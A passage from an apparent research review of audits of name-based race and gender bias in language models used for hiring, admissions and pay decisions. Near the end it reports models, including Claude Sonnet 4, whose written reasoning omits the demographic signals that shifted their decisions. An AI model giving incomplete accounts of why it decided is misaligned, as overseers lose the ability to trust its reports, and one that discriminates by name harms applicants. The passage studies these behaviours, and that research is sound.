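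When the description was negative but had no metrics, however, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student. In decisions about programmes for gifted children, African American boys scored 0.56 higher than the unlabelled student, compared with an average of 0.15 for racial labels without any description. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training against bias has overcorrected the models, but their experiment cannot test this.

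These results also depend on the choice of comparison. If a model rates every labelled student higher by the same amount, the study counts that as bias, even though no group has an advantage over another. The vague negative descriptions raised scores across racial groups, so part of the effect may come from having any label at all.

Concrete information reversed the bias on one question: whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. With vague praise, the models attributed the difficulties of immigrant and working-class students more to effort than those of the unlabelled student, by 0.25 and 0.23. With average grades and attendance, they attributed them more to outside circumstances, by 0.30 and 0.29. The effect was slightly larger with the concrete information, so a measure that ignored direction would not show the reversal.

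*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a related pattern in hiring decisions by 29 models. Candidates from marginalised groups were penalised more when the application lacked signs of productivity, but they gained more from the same qualifications when it had them. This would happen if a model started with a lower estimate of those candidates and gave their credentials more weight. More information would then narrow the gap and, for a strong enough candidate, reverse it.

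Not every model became less biased with better information. DeepSeek Reasoner, which works through a problem at length before answering, still rated labelled students 0.29 higher on average than the unlabelled student when it had ordinary grades and attendance, while the other models had moved towards zero. DeepSeek Chat, from the same developer and version, stayed close to the six-model average. The comparison with an unlabelled student is a problem here too, because Reasoner gave unusually high scores to White students as well as to other racial groups. Much of the 0.29 could therefore be a bonus for having any racial label. GPT-5.2's scores for 13 of the 14 groups were statistically indistinguishable from those for the unlabelled student, so there was little bias for extra information to remove.

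These figures are limited evidence about names because the prompts used explicit labels. The label "low-income" states a person's income level directly, while the name Lakisha Washington is at most a weak hint about it. The largest reduction was therefore in a bias that names can trigger only indirectly. Labels may also set off safeguards that names do not. Salinas and colleagues chose names partly because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated someone's race. The threefold reduction is good evidence that specific facts can displace a group stereotype, but the effect of a name could shrink by more or less than that.

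### Does the association disappear, or only its effect on the answer?

The underlying association may remain even when the gap in a model's answers shrinks. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, examined both the answers and the internal activity of three small models from 2024. The prompts contained questions from 20 occupations and ended with a remark about the user. In one version, for example, the user said only "I'm a woman", and in another she added that she was a developer.

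Fuentes and Mueller calculated the reading level of the answers from the length of words and sentences and the share of uncommon words. They also recorded how the model's internal activity differed between statements of expertise, such as having studied a topic for years, and statements by beginners, then checked how far each new prompt moved the model towards the expert pattern. The pattern affects decisions, at least when researchers manipulate it. In a separate hiring task, pushing the activity of Meta's Llama-3-8B towards the beginner end reduced its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%.

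The reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or gender, but it did vary with whether users said their income was high or low. Naming a relevant occupation generally reduced such differences. Inside the models, naming an occupation typically narrowed the spread between groups in two of the three but often widened it in the other, Google's Gemma-2-9B. This study also used labels, and its models are much smaller than those that companies are likely to use for screening. Even so, its results are a reason not to assume that a detail that equalises one kind of answer will equalise another.

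### Cutting a résumé down

The studies above start with almost nothing and add detail. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with a complete résumé and removes material to test whether a model's bias is statistical, and so sensitive to the amount of information, or taste-based.

The researchers took 300 real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction and removed the names and other signs of gender. They then made three versions of each résumé, one with the line "Gender: Male", one with "Gender: Female" and one with neither. They avoided names because a name signals more than gender. Ten models scored every version from 0 to 10, based first on the whole résumé and then on random selections of about 60%, 40% and 10% of its contents.

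All ten models ranked the female version above the male one on average, and in seven the gap was significant in at least one industry. In eight of the ten, the gap did not change significantly with résumé length, so Wang and colleagues classified the bias as taste-based. Of the other two, Llama3-8b shifted towards women as the résumé grew, while Claude-3-Sonnet's preference for women weakened. If the fitted equation uses natural logarithms, ten times as many words would reduce Claude-3-Sonnet's gap by about 0.15 of a rank.

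The result for the other eight models is evidence against the idea that more text is enough to shrink a demographic effect. Résumé length can matter, since shortening the résumés changed how GPT-4o treated applicants' distance from work and recent employment. But Wang and colleagues adjusted for 100 tests by requiring a p-value below 0.0005, so they could have missed a moderate change. Their measure also ignores how far apart the scores are. If the unlabelled and female versions both score 8, the male version ranks last whether it scores 7 or 5. So a bias could shrink a lot without changing the measure, as long as the scores did not tie.

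The shortest versions may also have contained too much evidence to show how the model behaves without any, since a tenth of a real résumé can still include a job title and a qualification. Wang and colleagues suggest in their final version that their results might apply to other sets of résumés, but the experiment provides weaker evidence about prompts that have only a name.

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested both whole résumés and versions with only a name and job title. It used three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar they are. The researchers compared the résumés with job descriptions in nine occupations, selected the closest 10% and checked whether the selection favoured one group. Embedding models don't generate written assessments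 of applications, so the results may not apply to a chatbot.

The share of gender tests with a significant result rose from 63% with whole résumés to 85.2% with titles alone, entirely because more tests favoured women. For race, nearly every test was significant at either length (93.7% and 96.2%). The differences between selection rates were larger with titles alone for both race and gender. Wilson and Caliskan point out that a name makes up a larger share of a short document, which could explain these increases even if the models did not weigh qualifications at all.

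Yet the models favoured White names more consistently when given whole résumés. They favoured White names in 85.1% of tests, compared with 62.9% for titles alone, while the share favouring Black names fell from 33.3% to 8.6%. Extra text therefore made the racial differences smaller on average but more uniform in direction. The results also depended strongly on the choice of names. When Wilson and Caliskan chose White and Black names that were about equally common in a large collection of text, more tests favoured Black names than White ones.

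In *Can AI Judge You?*, the most recent comparison, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed specific qualifications instead of random passages. They tested four current open models on résumés for 14 jobs in India and found no significant difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. But the scores for some individual pairs of names diverged after the researchers deleted required qualifications. GPT-OSS-120B gave both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 out of 100 with the complete software résumé. With two qualifications missing, it gave Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78.

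Such examples are weak evidence that missing information creates caste bias. Roy and colleagues chose them after seeing the scores, and they also found a gap of similar size where a model favoured the surname from the disadvantaged category. GPT-OSS-120B is also the model that produced many differences within pairs but almost no overall gap in the study by Gao and colleagues. Removing a required skill from a résumé also makes the candidate weaker, so the comparison changes the applicant's merit as well as the amount of information. It does suggest that scores can become less stable when an applicant no longer clearly meets the requirements.

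### Which details did the work?

Gaps disappeared most reliably when the prompt included a figure from which the model could work out the answer in a known way. Specific facts about the person were the next most reliable. Grades and attendance don't determine a college recommendation, but they leave the model much less to guess, and including them reduced the average bias by more than half in a study of much newer models. Praise, criticism and incomplete descriptions did not reliably remove gaps, and the length of the text did not predict its effect well.

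A résumé is usually more like the house description than the price-guide entry. It contains facts, such as three years at a dental practice, but no formula turns them into a decision to interview. Whether the model relies on these facts instead of the name depends on what it still has to guess, such as how long the applicant would stay.

An employer could deliberately supply an anchor, such as a test score and a pass mark. But an anchor can carry an earlier inequality into the decision. When Salinas and colleagues told GPT-4 that a lawyer had previously earned $128,000, it proposed about $129,000 with either set of names. If a previous employer had paid Lakisha Washington $110,000 for work that earned Emily Walsh $128,000, a model that stayed this close to the previous salary would offer Washington less. A name-substitution test would show no bias, because it gives both names the same previous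 salary.

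## Do name effects survive on full résumés?

A name can still change a language model's hiring decision when the model reads a detailed application. The average effect is usually a few percentage points or less, about the same as in tests that give only a name and a job title. The direction varies more. Some early tests with sparse prompts found an advantage for White names, while most tests with fuller applications have found a small advantage for women and often for minority applicants. This difference doesn't establish that adding a résumé reverses the bias, because the studies also used different models, questions and names, and a change of model alone can reverse the direction.

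### Hiring decisions from little more than a name

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the result of a job application. The prompt gave a first name, usually a job title, and at most a phrase such as "somewhat qualified". It did not say whether the applicant had succeeded, so the model had to decide. The researchers left out résumés because they would have introduced many other variables. They collected more than two million emails for 300 first names and trained a classifier to separate acceptances from rejections.

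The acceptance rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 1.60 to 3.78 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men had the lowest rate in three of the five models, but Black women had the highest rate in three, so the results were not simply a preference for White applicants. GPT-3.5 accepted 28.2% of Hispanic women and 24.5% of Hispanic men, its highest and lowest rates for any group. Its average rate for Hispanic names was close to its overall average, so a comparison by race alone would have missed its largest gap.

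For three of the models, An and colleagues also reported results by the qualification stated in the prompt. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates.

| Model | None stated | "Somewhat qualified" | "Highly qualified" | "Not qualified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 9.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
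| Llama 2 13B | 5.6 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

Calling the applicant "somewhat qualified" more than quadrupled the gap in Mistral 7B, halved it in Llama 2 7B and barely changed it in Llama 2 13B. As in the experiments with houses and basketball players, a vague description had no reliable effect.

The gaps for "highly qualified" applicants look small partly because they are measured in percentage points. Mistral 7B accepted nearly all of these applicants, rejecting 1.0% of Black women and 1.8% of Hispanic men. That gap is less than one percentage point, but in log-odds it is 0.58, which is larger than the 0.40 for the ten-point gap between White men and White women among "somewhat qualified" applicants.

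In *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 lists of eight first names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They asked the models to choose which candidate to hire for each of 40 occupations, and told them that the candidates had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose White women's names most often in 28 of the 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

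These counts show how widespread the preference was but not how strong. If a model rates eight candidates almost equally but one name very slightly higher, it may choose that name nearly every time. The same preference might not change any decision when the model assesses applicants separately. Nghiem and colleagues advise against asking a model to pick one candidate from several, because this arguably magnifies the risk of preferential treatment.

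The fill-in-the-blank test that Bhetwal and colleagues published in October 2026 has a similar limitation, and its sentences are not about hiring decisions. In a typical one, someone "just celebrated a 45th birthday". The general lean towards White names does not hold for every model. All five models in the detailed results (six in the paper's summary) leaned towards women's names, but only three leaned towards White names, and the other two leaned very slightly the other way.

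The order of the names affected the model's choice more than anything the names signalled. The odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds of choosing the second. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so it should not create a racial or gender preference by itself. But when a model often picks whichever name comes first, its choices reveal little about how it would judge an applicant, and the researchers call their test contrived.

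### The same candidate with and without a biography

Nghiem and colleagues also ran a salary experiment, which tests the effect of added information more directly. In one version, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 received a first name, an occupation and a statement that the candidate had passed an initial screening. In the other, they received a real person's biography with the name replaced and gendered pronouns removed. The experiment used 320 names, 28 occupations and 20 biographies per occupation.

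The biographies changed which men received the higher offers. Without them, GPT-3.5 offered White men above-average salaries in all nine occupations where the groups differed significantly, and Llama 3 favoured White men in nine of ten. With biographies, both models offered Black men significantly more than White men in 16 of the 28 occupations and significantly less in one or two.

For gender, the effect of the biographies depends on the measure:

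| Average pay gap between men's and women's names | GPT-3.5, no biography | GPT-3.5, biography | Llama 3, no biography | Llama 3, biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations with a significant gap | 1.13% | 0.73% | 3.75% | 1.17% |
| All 16 occupations matched to US pay data | 0.14% | 0.40% | 0.42% | 1.01% |

The top row probably exaggerates the gaps without biographies. Each model gave 640 answers per occupation without biographies and 12,800 with them. With fewer answers, only a large gap is likely to reach significance, so an average of significant gaps will tend to be too high. The bottom row avoids this problem by including the same occupations each time. It suggests that the biographies widened the gender gap, although the gap remained around 1% or less.

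The gaps also became more consistent in direction. Without a biography, GPT-3.5 offered women significantly more in three occupations and significantly less in one. With biographies, nearly all the significant gaps in both models favoured men. Wilson and Caliskan similarly found that the direction of racial gaps was more consistent with whole résumés than with job titles. The salary experiment is an imperfect test of context because only the short prompt mentioned the initial screening, but it is evidence that a fuller description of a candidate can reverse one name effect and strengthen another.

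*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models on 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns, asking separately whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what to pay. Across the models, women were about 14% more likely to get a job offer than men with the same résumés. Women also generally received higher ratings for their qualifications, but five of the seven models offered them less pay on average. Mistral offered women over ten cents less on the dollar in some industries, but under three cents less overall.

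Researchers using the same full résumés would therefore conclude that these models favour women if they asked only about hiring, and the opposite if they asked only about pay.

### What happens with developed applications?

Most audits of résumé screening use invented résumés. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, which the researchers obtained through a public records request. They used the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and recorded interview answers. The model received a job description, the résumé and a transcript of the answers, then summarised the candidate's strengths and weaknesses and rated the candidate from 1 to 5.

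The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed titles and pronouns as well as names, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a reference to a husband. The experiment tested a stronger signal than a name alone. The models could still detect that signal in a long file. When the researchers asked them to state the applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases.

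The models rated women slightly higher than men, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants slightly higher than White ones. The first version of the study covered eight models. The supplemental material for the published version covers 11 and converts the ratings into hiring decisions at different cut-offs. The resulting gaps were a few percentage points, and largest when the employer hired only candidates with the highest rating.

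Gaebler and colleagues then removed the interview transcripts and tested GPT-3.5 with the résumés alone. Women and minority applicants still scored slightly higher. So adding an interview to a résumé did not remove the effect in this model, but the experiment does not show how GPT-3.5 would have scored applicants given only a name.

A full application contains demographic clues besides the name. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs had little effect on the differences between GPT-3.5's ratings of real applicants from different demographic groups. Those differences could come from qualifications, the remaining clues or both. A test that changes only the name cannot detect bias caused by clues elsewhere in the application.

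The largest of these studies found a different racial pattern. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the email experiment, had several models score about 361,000 résumés. According to Roy and colleagues, the models gave higher scores to résumés with women's names but lower scores to those with Black men's names when qualifications were comparable.

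The results for women agree with those from the teaching applications. The results for Black men appear to conflict with them, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks because Gaebler and colleagues estimated one effect for race and one for gender. A penalty for Black men could disappear from the average effect for race if Black women gained as much. GPT-3.5's emails to Hispanic applicants showed how completely opposite effects for men and women can cancel out.

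Gao and colleagues gave their 14 models a structured record of education and employment. This record is more detailed than a name and job title, but it is less like an ordinary résumé than the Texas applications are. Of the 13 models newer than GPT-3.5, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference. Two of the nine results would not remain significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The largest gap was 3.01 percentage points, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

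That gap is larger in percentage points than GPT-3.5's, which was 2.12 points in favour of White names. But the order reverses in log-odds, because GPT-3.5 approved 91% of applications and Llama-3.1-8B approved 42%. The log-odds gaps are about 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the name influenced GPT-3.5's decisions about twice as strongly.

Gao and colleagues also tested gender in 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap. The 5.80-point gap came from Claude 3 Haiku, which had no significant racial gap, so a racial comparison alone would have made it look nearly unaffected by names.

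Roy and colleagues' audit of November 2026 found that the Indian surnames made no significant overall difference. It also tested 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups in the United States. Three of the four models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 between groups defined by race and gender. It gave one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 out of 100 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. So even among current models reading full résumés, a null result for one model or set of names may not apply to another.

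| Study | What the model received and did | Models | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | First name, usually a job title, sometimes a phrase about qualifications; wrote an acceptance or rejection | 5 older models | 1.60 to 3.78 points between highest and lowest groups; Hispanic men lowest in three models |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Eight first names and an occupation; chose one | GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | White women chosen most often in 28 and 26 of 40 occupations |
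| Bhetwal and colleagues | Two first names and an everyday sentence; chose one | 5 small models | Towards women's names in all five and White names in three |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real résumé and interview transcript; rated from 1 to 5 | 8, later 11, models available by mid-2024 | Slightly higher for women and, generally, minority applicants; a few points in hiring rates |
| An, Huang and colleagues | About 361,000 résumés; scored each one | Several | Higher for women, lower for Black men |
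| Gerszberg and colleagues | Real résumé; decided on hiring and pay | 7 older models | Women about 14% more likely to be hired, but offered less by five models |
| Gao and colleagues | Structured education and work record; answered yes or no | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | From 2.12 points for White names to 3.01 for Black names; four newer models with no significant gap |
| Roy and colleagues | Complete résumé and a version with qualifications removed; scored out of 100 | 4 current models | No significant overall difference by caste; with American names, significant differences in one model |

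Women have an advantage in hiring with both sparse and detailed applications, so adding information does not seem to eliminate it. The results for race are much less closely related to the amount of information.

### A newer model can look like a fuller file

GPT-3.5 preferred White women in a list of names, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial gap when it read an employment record. The more realistic prompt may not explain this difference, because GPT-5.4-mini also came out almost three years after GPT-3.5. When Gao and colleagues gave both models the same records, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names with GPT-3.5 to 0.14 points in favour of Black names with GPT-5.4-mini. A new model can therefore produce the whole apparent effect of context without any change in the applicant's file.

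Gao and colleagues and Gaebler and colleagues both suspect that the advantage for minority applicants comes from later training. After a model has learned from a large collection of text, developers train it further to behave as they want, which can include avoiding discrimination. The published version of the Texas study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), presents this explanation as a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after the later training, which neither team did.

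Gao and colleagues also suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved their models towards neutrality. The OpenAI models fit this account. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap. Other developers' models don't follow this pattern. Qwen3.5-397B, released in February 2026, favoured Black names by 1.04 points, and GLM-5.1, released in April, favoured them by 1.60. Model size or the developer's methods may matter as much as the date. Llama-3.3-70B had almost no racial gap, although it came out only four months after the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

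The start of the trend is also uncertain, because GPT-3.5 was the study's only model from 2023. Gaebler and colleagues tested several models from that period, including Claude 2 and Claude Instant, and the overall pattern already favoured women and minority applicants. The safest conclusion is that the direction of the name effect can change between models, not that all models favoured White men before 2024 and did the reverse afterwards.

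Several of these studies tested GPT-3.5, so its results can be compared across prompts. When given a list of names, it most often chose White women. When writing emails, it accepted White men slightly less often than average. It favoured women and minority applicants for the Texas teaching jobs, but men and White applicants when it read the records that Gao and colleagues had built. The last two results both come from detailed applications, so the difference between sparse and full prompts cannot explain why they conflict.

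The interview transcripts and the request for a written summary before the rating seem unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, because GPT-3.5's pattern in the Texas study persisted when the researchers removed either one. The two studies also differed in the jobs, the type of answer and the strength of the demographic signal, since only Gaebler and colleagues changed pronouns and titles throughout the file. The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Any of these differences could matter, and we can't tell from the two studies which ones do.

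The studies also used different kinds of names. An and colleagues used only first names and assigned a name to a racial group when most people with that name belonged to the group. Gaebler and colleagues used full names from North Carolina voter records, selected because they strongly indicated a particular race and gender. An equally biased model might show a larger effect in Gaebler and colleagues' study because the names were clearer signals. That larger effect could then be wrongly attributed to the longer applications.

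Of these comparisons between sparse and detailed prompts, Nghiem and colleagues' salary experiment came closest to changing only the information about the applicant, but it used two models that developers have long since replaced. The recent audits show that name effects can occur when a model reads a complete application, but they don't show whether the effects would have been larger without it.

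### No average gap, but different decisions

Like GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini had a negligible average gap but still changed many decisions. It gave different answers to the two versions of an application in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues tested, or about one in fourteen. It approved only the White-named version in 871 pairs and only the Black-named version in 904.

Gemma-4-31B, a Google model from the same month, gave different answers in only 547 pairs, but 354 of those favoured the Black-named applicant and 193 the White-named one, a significant gap of 0.67 points. Gemma-4-31B is therefore more concerning for discrimination between groups, although GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision with the name in three times as many pairs.

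Some of the score changes that Roy and colleagues found were large. After they removed required qualifications from an orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored "Rahul Damor" at 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" at 70. Both had scored 72 with the complete résumé. This example is hand-picked, like that of Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy.

Random variation could explain many of these cases. The supplemental material for the Texas study reports that repeated ratings of the same applicant vary by around 0.5 points on the five-point scale. If a model's scores for an unchanged résumé have a standard deviation of 10 points on a hundred-point scale, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 14, and a gap of 23 points or more would occur by chance in roughly one pair in ten. An audit with thousands of pairs would therefore produce many striking examples even if the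 model ignored names.

Alternatively, a model may respond consistently to particular names but in different directions for different jobs. It might always score Lakisha Washington above Emily Walsh for the accounts post and below her for a sales job. These effects could cancel out across an audit, but they would not be random for either applicant. Gaebler and colleagues partly checked for this by estimating each name's effect beyond the race and gender it signals, and found only small effects. Their check would not detect a name that helped in some applications and hurt in others.

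Repeating the requests can separate the two explanations. With 20 scores under each name, the difference between the averages in the example would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 3 points. A 23-point gap that remained would be strong evidence that the model was responding to the name. If the gap disappeared, the applicant would have faced the same unpredictability under any name, and the employer could reduce it by averaging several scores. Averaging would not help an applicant whose name lowered the score every time.

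How much a gap matters in practice also depends on where the employer sets the cut-off. Roy and colleagues estimated the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no recommendations. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was 73, so the surgeon would probably fail with either 30 or 70, despite the 40-point gap. For Nemotron-3-Ultra it was 56. That model gave one weakened legal résumé 78 under the name "Sneha Yadav" and 55 under "Sneha Jha". Only the first version would pass, so this 23-point gap could lose an applicant an interview.

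## Can details of the employer and the task bring name effects back?

A description of the employer can enlarge a name effect even when the model already has a full résumé. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested seven models that treated Black and White applicants almost equally in a simple screening prompt. When the prompt also described Meta's culture, all seven favoured Black applicants, by 2 to 12 percentage points. The weighting formula does not obviously predict this, because a description of Meta contains no evidence about the applicant.

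This is the main evidence that a more realistic prompt can make name effects larger. The effect may not hold for every model, since a 2026 audit designed to provoke bias in similar ways found very little.

### The simpler tests behind the experiment

Karvonen and Marks started from two earlier studies in which bias had looked small or easy to remove. One, by Tamkin and colleagues, used paragraph-long descriptions of people. When the descriptions stated a person's race and gender, Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured women and non-White people. When they used names instead, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant.

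Tamkin and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts. In one of the most effective, they told the model that the profile included details such as race only because of a technical quirk, and that it should decide as if those details weren't there. Together with a warning that discrimination is illegal, this instruction reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15 while leaving most decisions similar. The general pattern of bias held when they hinted in the prompt at a preference for a "clean-cut all-American type". But they warned that résumés, medical records or longer conversations might give different results.

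The other starting point, *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023), already used real résumés. GPT-3.5, Bard, Claude and Llama matched the résumés to job categories and summarised them. The models' performance was consistent across race and gender but varied with pregnancy status and political affiliation.

Karvonen and Marks took 120 of these résumés, all from information technology, and excluded nine very long ones, so even their simple prompt contained a full résumé. They then added details about the employer and the task, like the page about the family firm in Lakisha Washington's fourth prompt.

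### What happened when the prompt described Meta?

Each prompt told the model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate. It also contained one of four instructions against bias:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues against discriminating either for or against disadvantaged groups
- a request to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary requirements
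- a long statement on fairness, which warned that a model might favour one group even with good intentions

The employer descriptions came from the public careers pages of Meta, General Motors and Palantir, a data-analysis company. Meta's description listed three locations, praised "original thinkers" and "thoughtful risk-takers", and covered the company's values at length. The prompt told the model to keep this culture in mind but did not include a detailed job description, which Karvonen and Marks acknowledge as a limitation. The added details were therefore much more about the employer than about the work.

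The table compares the simple prompt with the Meta prompt when models answered only yes or no. The figures are averages over the four instructions, and a positive gap favours Black applicants. The last column converts the average acceptance rates to log-odds.

| Model | Acceptance rate, simple / Meta | Racial gap in points, simple / Meta | Gap in log-odds, simple / Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% / 40% | 1.9 / 11.6 | 0.17 / 0.49 |
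| Gemma-3 12B | 86% / 53% | −0.7 / 10.3 | −0.05 / 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% / 68% | 1.1 / 8.9 | 0.08 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% / 49% | 0.5 / 8.4 | 0.03 / 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 75% / 59% | 1.1 / 6.6 | 0.06 / 0.27 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% / 83% | 0.5 / 3.8 | 0.07 / 0.28 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% / 80% | 0.5 / 2.1 | 0.10 / 0.13 |

Mistral had the largest gap with the Meta prompt, up from 2% to 11% as rounded in the paper. The three commercial models, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, developed gaps of roughly 6 to 9 points.

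The Meta prompt also increased the advantage for women in most models, usually by less than it increased the racial gap. With that prompt, Mistral accepted women 6.8 points more often than men, and Claude accepted them 4.9 points more often. GPT-4o was already less neutral with the simple prompt, accepting women 3.8 points more often, and the gap grew to 6.1 points with the Meta prompt. The gender tests changed pronouns as well as names, which gave the models a stronger signal than a name alone.

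None of the four instructions worked well for every model. With the wording from Tamkin and colleagues, Mistral's racial gap was 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other three. Gemini's gap with the same wording was 10.8 points. GPT-4o had a gap of 1.3 points with the short legal reminder, but 9.6 with the request to check for hidden assumptions.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the bias came from a section of Meta's careers page about accessibility and people from varied backgrounds. They deleted the section from the prompt and retested the three commercial models, but the bias stayed about the same size. The bias also favoured Black and female applicants when the prompt described Palantir and a job in Texas.

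The deletion makes the explicit diversity language an unlikely explanation. But the models could have associated Meta's name with certain hiring practices, and the descriptions of Palantir and General Motors contained their own language about diverse views or backgrounds. The experiment also had no control with an equally long but irrelevant text, so it cannot separate the effect of the culture description from that of the company's name or the longer prompt.

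### Did the models only become stricter?

The Meta prompt made every model more selective. Mistral's acceptance rate fell by more than half, and a fall from such a high rate can widen a percentage-point gap even if the name's influence hasn't changed.

The lower acceptance rate explains only part of the increase in most of the models. If Mistral's shift had stayed at 0.17 in log-odds, its gap with the Meta prompt would have been about 4 points instead of 11.6. Claude's gap would have been about 2 points instead of 8.9. For Gemma-2 27B, though, the lower acceptance rate alone would have produced a gap of about 1.6 points, close to the 2.1 that Karvonen and Marks found.

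Karvonen and Marks also asked three models to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. They then added a selectivity rule, telling the models that the company had more than 200 applicants for 10 interviews and wanted only those in roughly the top 10% of IT professionals. All the prompts in the next table included the Meta description.

| Model | Measure | Reasoning | Reasoning and selectivity rule |
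|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Acceptance rate | 84% | 62% |
| | Racial gap in points | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| | Gap in log-odds | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Acceptance rate | 87% | 47% |
| | Racial gap in points | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| | Gap in log-odds | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | Acceptance rate | 80% | 20% |
| | Racial gap in points | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| | Gap in log-odds | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the bias and that the selectivity rule brought it back. Gemini's results fit that conclusion well, but GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by 3.8 points when it gave its reasoning. That was down from 6.6 points without reasoning, but the gap in log-odds hardly changed, from 0.27 to 0.24. With reasoning, GPT-4o mainly became more likely to accept any applicant. Claude's results cannot show the effect of reasoning, because the researchers used Claude Sonnet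 4 without it and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with it.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) also casts doubt on reasoning as a remedy. It tested 18 models on Singaporean résumés that had no names but still contained cultural clues such as languages and hobbies. Asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and sometimes increased it.

None of the three models accepted close to 10% of applicants under the selectivity rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted 62%. Mistral, which answered without reasoning, accepted about 65% when the prompt combined the rule with General Motors' description, but only 40% with Meta's description and no rule. So an employer's description of itself can affect the number of interviews as much as an explicit quota does.

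Log-odds don't fully show whether stricter standards caused the wider gaps. Suppose the simple prompt leaves most résumés far above the bar, and the Meta prompt raises the bar so that many are borderline. The same small preference for a name would then change many more decisions, and the log-odds calculated from acceptance rates could rise as well. Recording the probability of "yes" for each résumé, as Tamkin and colleagues did for their prompts, would show whether Meta's description increased the preference or only made more applicants borderline.

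The description may also have changed which qualities the model assessed. A résumé contains good evidence that someone can manage a computer network, but much less evidence that they are an original thinker or would suit Meta's culture. The weighting formula gives beliefs about a group more influence when evidence about the relevant quality is weaker. This explanation is speculative, and it would require a belief that Black and female applicants fit the culture better.

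### What reasons did the models give?

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' answers for relevant words and had GPT-4o review them, but found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

They then examined Claude Sonnet 4 using its built-in reasoning, which Anthropic trained to work through problems at length. With the Meta description and a looser selectivity rule, it selected Black and female candidates for interviews at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender in those cases.

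One of these résumés described a military IT specialist with about 20 years of experience. Under the name Tamika Williams, Claude considered the government experience transferable and recommended an interview despite some problems with the résumé's format. Under the name Todd Baker, it treated the format and the government background as reasons for rejection. This resembles Thagard and Kunda's model, in which readers interpret the same push differently depending on who did it. However, Claude may have decided first and then found reasons to justify its decision.

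The 63 cases are weaker evidence of a hidden motive than they seem. A 10-point gap requires a net change in only about one pair in ten, but the answers changed for more than half of the résumés. Many of those changes may have been random or favoured White or male candidates. Claude would have no reason to mention race where it had no influence. The overall gap shows that the demographic signal affected some decisions, but not which ones.

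A larger study supports the finding that reasoning can omit such an influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, all of which reasoned before answering, on 1,336 hiring cases from Karvonen and Marks's dataset. The researchers used a language model to suggest attributes that might affect the decision and to write a pair of résumés for each one. They reported an effect as unmentioned if it was statistically significant and the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

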